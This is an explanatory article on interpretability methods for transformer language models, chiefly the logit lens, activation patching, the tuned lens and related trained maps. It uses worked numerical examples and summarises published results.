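# Activation patching and the logit lens: tracing information flow in transformer models

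## How a transformer carries information, and what it means to locate a computation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns a text into a row of vectors, one for each piece of the text, revises them through a stack of layers, and uses the final version to predict the next piece. The intermediate vectors are long lists of numbers, and nobody designed what they encode. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have two standard methods for studying these vectors. The logit lens passes an intermediate vector through the model's own output layer and reads off the words that score highest. Activation patching copies an intermediate vector from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. People use both methods to say where in a model something happens, but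 "where" can have more than one meaning.

### One prompt through a decoder-only model

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should continue with "Rome". Suppose the model is decoder-only, the GPT-style design with a single stack of layers. Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units for which the model has vectors. Tokens need not be whole words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts four tokens for "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so this four-word prompt occupies at least seven positions.

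The model looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, which is a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then produces a new vector for every position. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page from a course on these methods, presents this process as a grid of token positions by layers. Each cell contains a hidden state, written $h_i^l$, which is the vector for position $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

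Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the hidden states by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each position. For position $i$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of each position $j$, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. The resulting weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. The head's output at $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that the query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies from them and how it writes that information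 at $i$.

In a decoder-only model, a causal mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. Three facts about the example follow from this without an experiment. The state at "The" is the same at every layer whether the next word is "Colosseum" or "Louvre", so it cannot encode the landmark. The first position that can encode the full name is the last of its four tokens. The position of "in", where the model has to predict "Rome", can receive information about the landmark only through attention.

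Unlike attention, the MLP processes each position separately, with the same weights at every position. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix holds patterns to match against the hidden state and the second holds the vectors that the MLP outputs when a pattern matches. On this reading, an MLP at the last token of "Colosseum" could match the landmark and output a vector that encodes its city.

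Neither sublayer replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it:

$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_1^{l-1}),\dots,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l-1})\big)$$

$$h_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(m_i^l)\big)$$

Here $m_i^l$ is the halfway state, after attention and before the MLP. The Northeastern course shortens this to "old state plus attention plus MLP", which is fine as long as one remembers that in the full version the MLP reads a state to which attention has already added. Written out over all $L$ layers, the final state at a position is a plain sum:

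$$h_i^L = h_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{attn}_i^l + \mathrm{mlp}_i^l\big)$$

where the lower-case terms are the sublayers' outputs at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; it is the channel through which the layers communicate. What one layer writes stays in the stream until some later layer writes its negative, so a fact that enters at layer 8 is normally still there at layer 15.

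$\mathrm{Norm}$ in these formulas stands for normalisation, which controls the size of the vectors. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The first transformers normalised after each addition, which rescales the stream itself at every step. Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models instead normalise each sublayer's input, which leaves the sum intact.

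After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z_i = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i^L)\,W_U$$

The entries of $z_i$ are the logits, one score per possible next token, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Rome" has the highest logit at the position of "in". The model makes a prediction at every position, including one for what follows "The", although a chat interface shows only the last one. To generate a second token, the model appends the first to the prompt and runs again.

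The logit lens is possible because the unembedding accepts any vector of length $d$ and hidden states at every layer have that length, so it can be applied to a state from any layer. Activation patching is possible because the layers above $l$ compute their outputs entirely from the hidden states at layer $l$, so replacing one of those states tests what depends on it. Since the final hidden state is a sum and multiplication by $W_U$ distributes over addition, the logit for "Rome" splits into one contribution per head and per MLP. The split is exact only if one holds the divisor in the final normalisation fixed, since that divisor depends on the whole vector.

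In some recent models, the residual stream is no longer a plain sum of layer outputs. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widen it into several parallel streams; a learned matrix mixes them between layers, and each sublayer reads a weighted combination of ordinary width. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), outputs add up as usual within groups of four transformer blocks, but each layer reads a softmax-weighted mixture of its own group's partial sum and the results of earlier groups. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams and patched them one at a time. Most streams had an effect that was low or faded with depth, but one kept a strong influence on the output well into the middle layers. Locating a computation in a model with several streams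 therefore requires specifying the stream as well as the layer and position.

### Encoder and decoder

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model with two stacks, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the target sentence. Decoder-only models have since largely replaced that layout for general-purpose work, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), though it can still have the advantage where input and output are clearly separate. T5 (text tasks), NLLB (translation) and Whisper (speech) all use it, and developers still build new encoder-decoders. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released T5Gemma 2, a set of encoder-decoders converted from decoder-only Gemma 3 models (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025). The largest has about 4 billion parameters in the encoder and another 4 billion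 in the decoder.

An encoder follows the same update rule as a decoder-only model but has no causal mask, so every position reads from every other. Information about a word may therefore be at any position in the sentence. In "The Colosseum is in", for example, the state at "The" can carry information about the landmark from the first layer on, so the earlier argument for ruling out that position no longer holds.

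The encoder output consists of the states after the last encoder layer, usually with a final normalisation. The decoder has its own residual stream, which starts from the embeddings of the output tokens generated so far, and its self-attention is causal. Between self-attention and the MLP, each decoder layer has a third sublayer, cross-attention, which takes its queries from the decoder's state and its keys and values from the encoder output. The two kinds of layer compare as follows, where $h$ is the state that enters a layer, $h'$ is the state that leaves it, and $E$ is the encoder output.

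| Step | Decoder-only model | Decoder of an encoder-decoder model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $a = h + \mathrm{SelfAttn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ | $a = h + \mathrm{SelfAttn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ |
| Cross-attention | none | $c = a + \mathrm{CrossAttn}(\mathrm{Norm}(a),\,E)$ |
| MLP | $h' = a + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(a))$ | $h' = c + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(c))$ |

The table shows normalisation in the same place as in T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, moved normalisation out of the residual path and onto each sublayer's input.

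$E$ carries no layer index because every decoder layer reads the same finished encoder output. Decoder layer 3, for example, has no access to encoder layer 3. Zhang and colleagues tried a more efficient variant with cross-attention in only one decoder layer out of six, but it lost about 1.3 points on their benchmark average, so they kept cross-attention in every decoder layer. In T5Gemma 2, cross-attention and self-attention share a single module.

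*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that encoder-decoder transformers have no residual stream running from encoder to decoder, so the logit lens applies only to the decoder. The output of an encoder layer can reach the unembedding only through the keys and values of cross-attention.

### What "at layer 20" can mean

The claim that a decoder-only model recalls the Colosseum's city at layer 20 might mean one of three things. The first is that "Rome" can be read off the hidden state there. The second is that changing that state would change the city the model outputs. The third is that layer 20 itself produces the answer, because its MLP or one of its attention heads takes in vectors that do not yet encode the city and outputs one that does. The logit lens addresses the first meaning by checking whether the model's output layer can turn the state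 at a given layer and position into the answer. Activation patching addresses the second by replacing that state with another and checking whether the output changes. Neither method directly tests the third.

The residual sum alone can make these differ. Suppose the MLP of layer 8 writes the city into the state at the last token of "Colosseum", a head in layer 20 copies it to "in", and nothing erases it on the way. The output then depends on the state at the "Colosseum" position after every layer from 8 to 19, although layers 9 to 19 contribute nothing to the answer. The state at "in" does not contain the city before layer 20. The city may not be readable there just after layer 20 either, if the head writes it in directions that the unembedding does not map to the word "Rome" and a later MLP has to convert it.

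A trained model can encode a variable that its output does not need. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. They could recover the nesting depth using probes, small models fitted to predict a variable from the hidden states. Deleting the directions that encode depth did not reduce accuracy on their harder test sets. However, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. Further interventions on queries and keys suggested that the depth signal still plays some part in steering attention.

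The reverse mismatch also occurs, so choosing layers by probe accuracy alone can lead to the wrong ones. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in simple synthetic images. In the final layers, their probes read the count from the states at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those states changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse at the same positions, but copying the state of one object from a two-object image onto the same object in a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2.

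It is also risky to infer from a patching result that a component's weights store the fact or skill being tested. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts in GPT-J, by now an old model, and compared how strongly a form of patching pointed to a layer with how well they could rewrite the fact by editing that layer's MLP. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and the patching result explained another 0.1%. Researchers have since begun to test the weights themselves. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a base model and a copy trained further to follow instructions better. They give both the same input, move the weights of one head or one MLP neuron from the trained copy into the base model, and measure how much of the copy's internal "follow the instruction" state this restores. The weights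 that restored it belonged largely to early components, while attention heads in the middle layers collected the signal and passed it on. A middle-layer head can therefore matter a great deal in an activation patching experiment even though its own weights hold little of the skill. Weight patching requires two models with the same architecture, and it can only credit weights that differ between them.

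## The logit lens: reading hidden states as words

To use the logit lens, one runs the model on a prompt, records the hidden state $h_i^l$ at position $i$ and layer $l$, and puts it through the final normalisation and the unembedding, followed by a softmax:

$$p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_i^l)\,W_U\big)$$

$\mathrm{Norm}_f$ is the model's final normalisation, including its learned scale and shift. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At the last layer, these probabilities are the model's output. At an earlier layer, they are the output the model would give if all later layers added nothing at that position, because the residual sum would then remain $h_i^l$.

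The method needs no training, and a single run of the model provides the hidden states for every layer and position. Researchers usually show the results as a heatmap of layers by positions. Lincroft and colleagues describe each cell as holding the most probable token and one number, such as the token's probability or rank.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the lens gave these logits at the position of "in" in "The Colosseum is in":

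| Token | Logit, middle layer | Probability | Logit, late layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.11 |
| the | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.04 |

For the middle layer, the softmax exponentiates the logits to get 2.72, 1.65 and 1, then divides each by their total, 5.37. For the late layer, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and the total is 23.80.

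Between the two layers, "Rome" gained on both alternatives. Its lead over "Paris" grew from 0.5 to 2 logits, which raises the odds from about 1.6 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 3, 2.5 and 2 would give the same probabilities as 1, 0.5 and 0. The rise in the logit of "Rome" from 1 to 3 therefore doesn't show by itself that "Rome" became more likely. The probability of "Paris" fell by almost two thirds even though its logit rose, so the fall doesn't show that some layer suppressed "Paris".

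The model also never computes the 51% probability for "Rome" at the middle layer in a normal run, so it would be a mistake to call that figure the model's confidence. The next layer takes the whole vector as input, rather than a list of word scores. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the later layers use may not appear among the top tokens at all. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes explanations from vocabulary projection as correlational. The example also doesn't show which of the sublayers between the two layers caused the change.

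### Why it works, and what it showed in GPT-2

Training applies the unembedding only to final states, so earlier states may not decode into meaningful words. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens in 2020, pointed out that a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 does but rotate its vectors at every layer. The hidden states would keep all their information, but the lens would decode them into nonsense.

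nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving a vector as it is takes no effort, and information stays in the same directions unless a layer has some reason to move it. Developers also usually train with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which makes one large change more expensive than several small ones that add up to the same thing. Together these favour a prediction that takes shape gradually in one set of directions. This idea is older than the lens: *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces it to work from 2017 and 2018 on residual networks, the wider family of networks in which layers add to their input.

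The original experiments applied the logit lens to GPT-2 as it processed a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the largest version, with 48 layers, the top tokens were typically nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of the right kind, then better guesses, though some of these phases could be missing. After "an aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" at some layers and the final prediction was a comma, but the correct word was "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates, even where it was not yet first.

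The early layers almost never looked like the input, even though the state at each position starts out as the embedding of the token there and GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. After a single layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input token. nostalgebraist later qualified this, noting that the jump was smaller when measured from the input's side and that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Some input tokens also stayed much more readable than others, such as the first "plasma" in a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. At the point where the model had to repeat the word, "plasma" ranked first only in the very last layers.

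In some other models, the lens returns the input token through much of the lower half of the stack, one of several failures that led researchers to develop trained lenses. The words can also be intermediate steps rather than guesses about the next token. *J-Space*, a post from August 2026, applies the lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To get to the number of legs, a model has to go from webs to a spider and from the spider to eight, but the word "spider" need not appear in the output. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* says the paper claims that the logit lens can find such intermediate variables, but that a newer method, the Jacobian lens, does it better. The reviewers replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The top word at a middle layer may therefore be a draft of the answer or a step toward it, and the lens alone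 does not distinguish the two.

### Projecting parts of the computation

Researchers also project vectors other than full hidden states. The simplest case is the output of one attention or MLP sublayer, before the model adds it to the stream. This gives the component's share of the final logits, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls its direct logit attribution. With the normalisation written out, the contribution of a component with output $c$ to the logit of token $t$ is

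$$\mathrm{DLA}_c(t) = \frac{\gamma \odot c}{s}\cdot w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the column of $W_U$ for that token, $\gamma$ is the learned scale of the final normalisation (multiplied in coordinate by coordinate), and $s$ is the divisor that the normalisation computed for the complete final state. With LayerNorm one first subtracts the mean of $c$. These contributions, plus those of the initial embedding and the learned shift, add up to the actual logit.

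Direct logit attribution divides $c$ by $s$, whereas applying the logit lens to $c$ would divide it by its own size. If a head's output were a tenth the size of the final state, the lens would make its contribution ten times too large. The lens still shows which words a component favours, but calculating how many logits the component adds requires $s$.

Direct logit attribution also measures only a component's direct effect on the output. In the earlier hypothetical example, the layer-8 MLP writes the city at the "Colosseum" position, so its direct contribution to the logit of "Rome" at "in" is zero. The method attributes the city's effect on that logit entirely to the layer-20 head that copies the city to "in".

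An attention head's weighted sum of values has fewer than $d$ dimensions until the output matrix maps it into the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, tested whether one can skip the output matrix by padding this vector with zeros. They took 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters, answered correctly, and compared each head's top 50 tokens with those of the whole attention sublayer, the layer and the final output. The head's tokens were unrelated to the others when the output matrix was skipped. When it was applied, the overlap grew with depth, except for a drop in the last layers. Only the few heads with the largest outputs shared many of their top tokens with their sublayer.

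An MLP can be split further. Its output is a weighted sum of the rows of its second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j m_j\, v_j$$

If we view the MLP as a memory, the value vectors $v_j$ are the stored outputs and the coefficients $m_j$ are the match strengths. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) projected the value vectors one at a time in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Ignoring normalisation, adding $m_j v_j$ to the state multiplies the odds of each token by $\exp(m_j\, v_j \cdot w_t)$, up to a constant that all tokens share. Each vector therefore has a fixed ranking of words, and its coefficient determines how strongly it changes their odds. In GPT-2 the coefficient can be negative, in which case the vector lowers the odds of its top words.

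To test whether the rankings were meaningful, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for themes among the top 30 tokens of sampled vectors. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. The students could assign only 37% of the tokens to a theme, though the task was hard and they probably missed some. For random vectors with similar statistics, the share was 16%. Complete MLP outputs were harder to interpret than single vectors, with a share of only 11.8% after excluding themes made up of common function words and punctuation. The researchers also used the rankings to change the model's output, which is better evidence that the rankings are meaningful. They picked ten vectors with top words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to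 30.8%, with some loss of fluency. These results come from a small, old model, but researchers still use the technique. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

Value vectors are weights, so projecting them requires no prompt. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this to all the weight matrices. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices gives a $d \times d$ matrix that maps what the head reads to what it writes. Multiplying this matrix by the embeddings on both sides gives a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry estimates how much attending to the row's token promotes the column's token. Doing the same with the query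 and key matrices gives a table of which tokens attend to which.

For GPT-2 such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Dar and colleagues looked only at the largest entries for a few hand-picked heads. Some of these heads linked tokens by geography, others by gender or spelling. This shows that readable heads exist, but not how common they are. The tables are also approximate, because heads above the first layer read hidden states that already contain context, not bare embeddings. In a more controlled test, they fine-tuned the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the change in the weights. For the query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix, the top words were often ones like "amazing" and "masterpiece". Oddly, this was not true of the matrices that write to the residual stream.

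Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, projected gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes each weight. The gradient of a weight matrix has far too many entries to read, but it is a sum of one simple product per prompt token:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $x_i$ is the vector that entered the matrix at position $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the error signal passed back from the layers above. Projecting $n$ vectors is therefore enough. Katz and colleagues projected the inputs $x_i$ for the first MLP matrix and the error signals $\delta_i$ for the second, because these vectors have length $d$. In their example, they train a model to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the current input, which projects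 to "team", and this changes how strongly the MLP responds to similar inputs. The update to the second matrix moves the output towards the embedding of "Paris". They call the two updates together "imprint and shift". The raw error signal has the opposite sign to the update, so the new answer should appear at the bottom of its list of words, not the top.

### Summary measures and the choices behind them

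Heatmaps are hard to compare across hundreds of prompts, so papers usually reduce each one to a few numbers. The rank of a token is its place in the list, with 1 for the most probable. The divergence from the final distribution, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes all tokens into account:

$$D\big(p^L\,\|\,p^l\big) = \sum_t p^L(t)\,\log\frac{p^L(t)}{p^l(t)}$$

If the late layer in the worked example is the last one, the middle layer has a divergence of about 0.26. Swapping the two distributions would give 0.32, so the order has to be stated. The rank of "Rome" is 1 at both layers.

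The saturation layer is the earliest layer whose top token is the model's final answer and remains so at every later layer:

$$l^{*} = \min\{\,l : \arg\max p^{k} = \arg\max p^{L}\ \text{for all}\ k \ge l\,\}$$

Geva and colleagues measured where this happened in 10,000 examples from Wikipedia. In a 24-layer GPT-2, only about 12% of predictions had saturated by the halfway point, and 34% did so only at the last layer. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, 35% had saturated by halfway. The GPT-2 figures are consistent with nostalgebraist's observation that its predictions are often nearly complete long before the end, because a token can be among the top few for many layers before it ranks first. Both models are old and their results differ widely, so it is best to measure saturation separately for each model. Researchers have since done this for other kinds of models, including the speech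 recogniser Whisper.

The saturation layer is also fragile because it depends only on which token ranks first. If "Rome" leads from layer 12 to layer 30 of a 32-layer model, slips to second at layer 31 and returns to first at layer 32, the saturation layer is 32. The measure ignores margins, so the narrow lead in the middle layer of the worked example counts as much as the wide lead later. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space or a capital letter. These tokens split the word's probability, which can let another word rank first. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tracks the probabilities of "yes" and "no" through the layers, avoids this problem by summing over the spellings and, for the Chinese-developed Qwen, over the Chinese equivalents.

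Papers also differ on normalisation. *Emergent Introspection* uses the model's final normalisation, as in the formula at the start of this section. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, reads each layer twice, before attention and before the MLP, and applies the normalisation that belongs to each point. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and the survey by Zhang and colleagues give formulas with no normalisation. nostalgebraist's original plots normalised the states but left out the learned scale and shift.

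Leaving out the divisor changes probabilities and divergences but not the order of the tokens, so ranks and saturation layers stay the same. If a state tripled in length without changing direction, logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 would become 3, 1.5 and 0, and the probability of the top token, "Rome", would rise from 0.51 to 0.79. Hidden states usually grow longer with depth, so a heatmap without normalisation can show rising confidence that comes from length alone. Leaving out the learned scale can also change the order of the tokens. For example, in a model with two dimensions, where the first coordinate is the logit of "Rome" and the second that of "Paris", the state (2, 1) ranks "Rome" first. A learned scale of 0.4 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second changes the logits to 0.8 and 1, which ranks "Paris" first. To measure how much this matters for GPT-2's value vectors, Geva and colleagues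 compared the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation. The two lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with almost nothing for random vectors, so leaving out normalisation often changes the exact words but mostly preserves the themes.

Both issues affect the extraction event, which applies the top-1 criterion to a sublayer's own output. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, count one whenever the output of an attention sublayer at the last position, projected without normalisation, has the model's final answer as its top token:

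$$\arg\max\big(\mathrm{attn}_N^l\,W_U\big) = \arg\max p_N^L$$

They apply the same test to MLP outputs. Of 1,209 factual prompts that the largest GPT-2 completed correctly, 68.2% had an extraction event in at least one attention sublayer and 31.3% in at least one MLP. At these events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the state at the subject's last token, so attention did more than copy the top word from there. For 30.2% of the events, they found a head whose weights, projected using Dar and colleagues' method, already linked a token of the subject to the answer. Researchers have since run the same test on mT5, a multilingual version of T5.

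The percentages depend heavily on the criterion. It is lenient because a prompt counts if any one of 48 layers passes, and the match need only cover the first token of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington". It is also strict, because only the top-ranked token counts. Katz and Belinkov gave GPT-2 small the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it completes with "Mary". At one attention sublayer the output projected to "John", with "Mary" second at around 2%. After the model added this output to the residual stream, the lens gave "Mary" almost 93%. Under the top-1 criterion this sublayer extracted the wrong name, even though the state it helped to produce favoured the right one.

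## Why the logit lens misreads some states, and trained replacements for it

nostalgebraist's hypothetical model, which rotates its vectors at every layer, is an extreme case of representational drift, where different layers encode the same information in different directions. Milder drift can also make the logit lens miss information or show the wrong word.

Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that a middle layer of the earlier two-dimensional model, whose coordinates are the logits of "Rome" and "Paris", encodes Rome as (0, 2). A later layer then adds (2, −2), giving (2, 0). The middle state already determines that the model will answer "Rome", but the logit lens shows "Paris" there. The lens can also be wrong when later layers add the same vector to every state. If they add (3, 0), the lens gives "Rome" too low a logit at the middle layer on every prompt, because it leaves out all later additions.

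### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, looked for drift in Pythia 12B, an open model. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which measures how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Two coordinates with very large variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison between layers. Without them, the matrices became steadily less similar as the layers got further apart. This is indirect evidence of drift, since the covariance would also change if the layers only added new information.

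The lens outputs were more direct evidence that the logit lens misreads some states. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M (both 2022), the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B (2021), the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 on an example text, even in a version that kept the model's last layer.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. They measured this bias as the divergence between the lens distribution and the final distribution, each averaged over many positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger. With a bias this large in the lens, a token can appear to gain probability through the layers on every prompt, so a heatmap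 does not show that a model is revising its prediction in response to evidence.

More recent models still have this problem in their lower layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt with the answer "red", which the model reaches through the intermediate step "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

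### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer its own affine map, which is a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, and applies it before the usual normalisation and unembedding:

$$q_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_i^l A_l + b_l)\,W_U\big)$$

In the two-dimensional example, a matrix that swaps the coordinates would correct the first error, and $b_l = (3, 0)$ would correct the second. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, to minimise the average divergence of the lens distribution from the model's final one:

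$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p_i^L\,\|\,q_i^l\big)\big]$$

Each map starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took less than an hour to train on eight GPUs. In the largest GPT-2, which has 1,600 dimensions, each map's matrix has about 2.6 million entries, compared with 80 million if each layer had its own unembedding matrix.

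The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested (all from 2023 or earlier), and had much less bias. The choice of lens could reverse a finding. Using Pythia 12B, they tested whether examples with a late saturation layer were also the ones the model took longest to learn in training. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

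The tuned lens can also help detect prompt injections, which are texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, an outlier detector using the tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions separated injected from normal prompts perfectly, scoring 1.00 where 0.5 is chance. The same detector scored 0.61 with the logit lens. However, a simple distance measure on the middle layer's hidden states also scored 1.00, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine tasks.

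A lens could predict the output well from features that the model does not use, so Belrose and colleagues added a causal test. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most changed the lens distribution when the state's component along them was set to its average value. They then made the same change in the model's own hidden states and measured the effect on the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's components along the ten most important directions with those from another text. The lens and model outputs shifted towards similar tokens, and at every layer the tuned lens matched the model's shift somewhat better than the logit lens did.

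### Regression from one layer to another

In the same month, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a matrix that predicts a later hidden state instead of the output distribution. They ran the model on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, recorded the states at layers $l$ and $l'$ at one random position in each, and fitted a linear regression:

$$\min_A \sum_s \big\|h_s^l A - h_s^{l'}\big\|^2$$

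If $l'$ is the last layer, the unembedding can turn the predicted state into words. Regression can also predict the state at any other layer, which the tuned lens cannot do. But squared error counts every coordinate, including those that hardly affect the output, and a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate the fit. The tuned lens's loss penalises only errors that change the predicted words.

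In the 48-layer GPT-2, the regression map's top token matched the model's final top token 28% to 45% of the time in early layers. Up to layer 44, the match rate was over 20 percentage points higher with the map than without it. The gain was larger for the encoder-only BERT, where unmapped states were poor approximations of states at most other layers. Yom Din and colleagues also judged by hand whether BERT's top five tokens fitted the sentence grammatically. Over all layers, 85.4% fitted with the map and 52.8% without it.

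Some papers use the name "tuned lens" for a regression map. The "tuned lens" baseline in *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), for example, is a regression with a constant term, so its scores are not direct evidence about Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens.

### Does a trained map read the answer or compute it?

Suppose a middle state encodes Mars but not yet red. A map trained to predict the final output can learn to turn the Mars direction into the "red" direction, because that lowers its loss. The lens will then show "red" at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

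Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this objection against probes in general in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The probe can only do this by memorising the labels. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success at parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the labels, which matters here because the tuned lens and the regression map are about as simple.

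One way to address this is to limit the map's capacity. Hewitt and Liang cut their probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% but hardly changed its accuracy on parts of speech. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) similarly limits maps between layers by forcing the hidden state through a bottleneck with 1% of its dimensions. A narrow map can store fewer associations, but it may still store the most common ones.

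Belrose and colleagues reply that they train the map to match the model's own output rather than human labels, so training does not reward it for learning anything the model has not learned. This answers the worry that a lens might add outside knowledge, but it does not help with the Mars example, because the model has also learned to associate Mars with red but makes the association only in later layers. A lens that computes "red" from Mars would also pass their causal test, because removing the Mars direction makes "red" less likely in both the lens distribution and the model's output.

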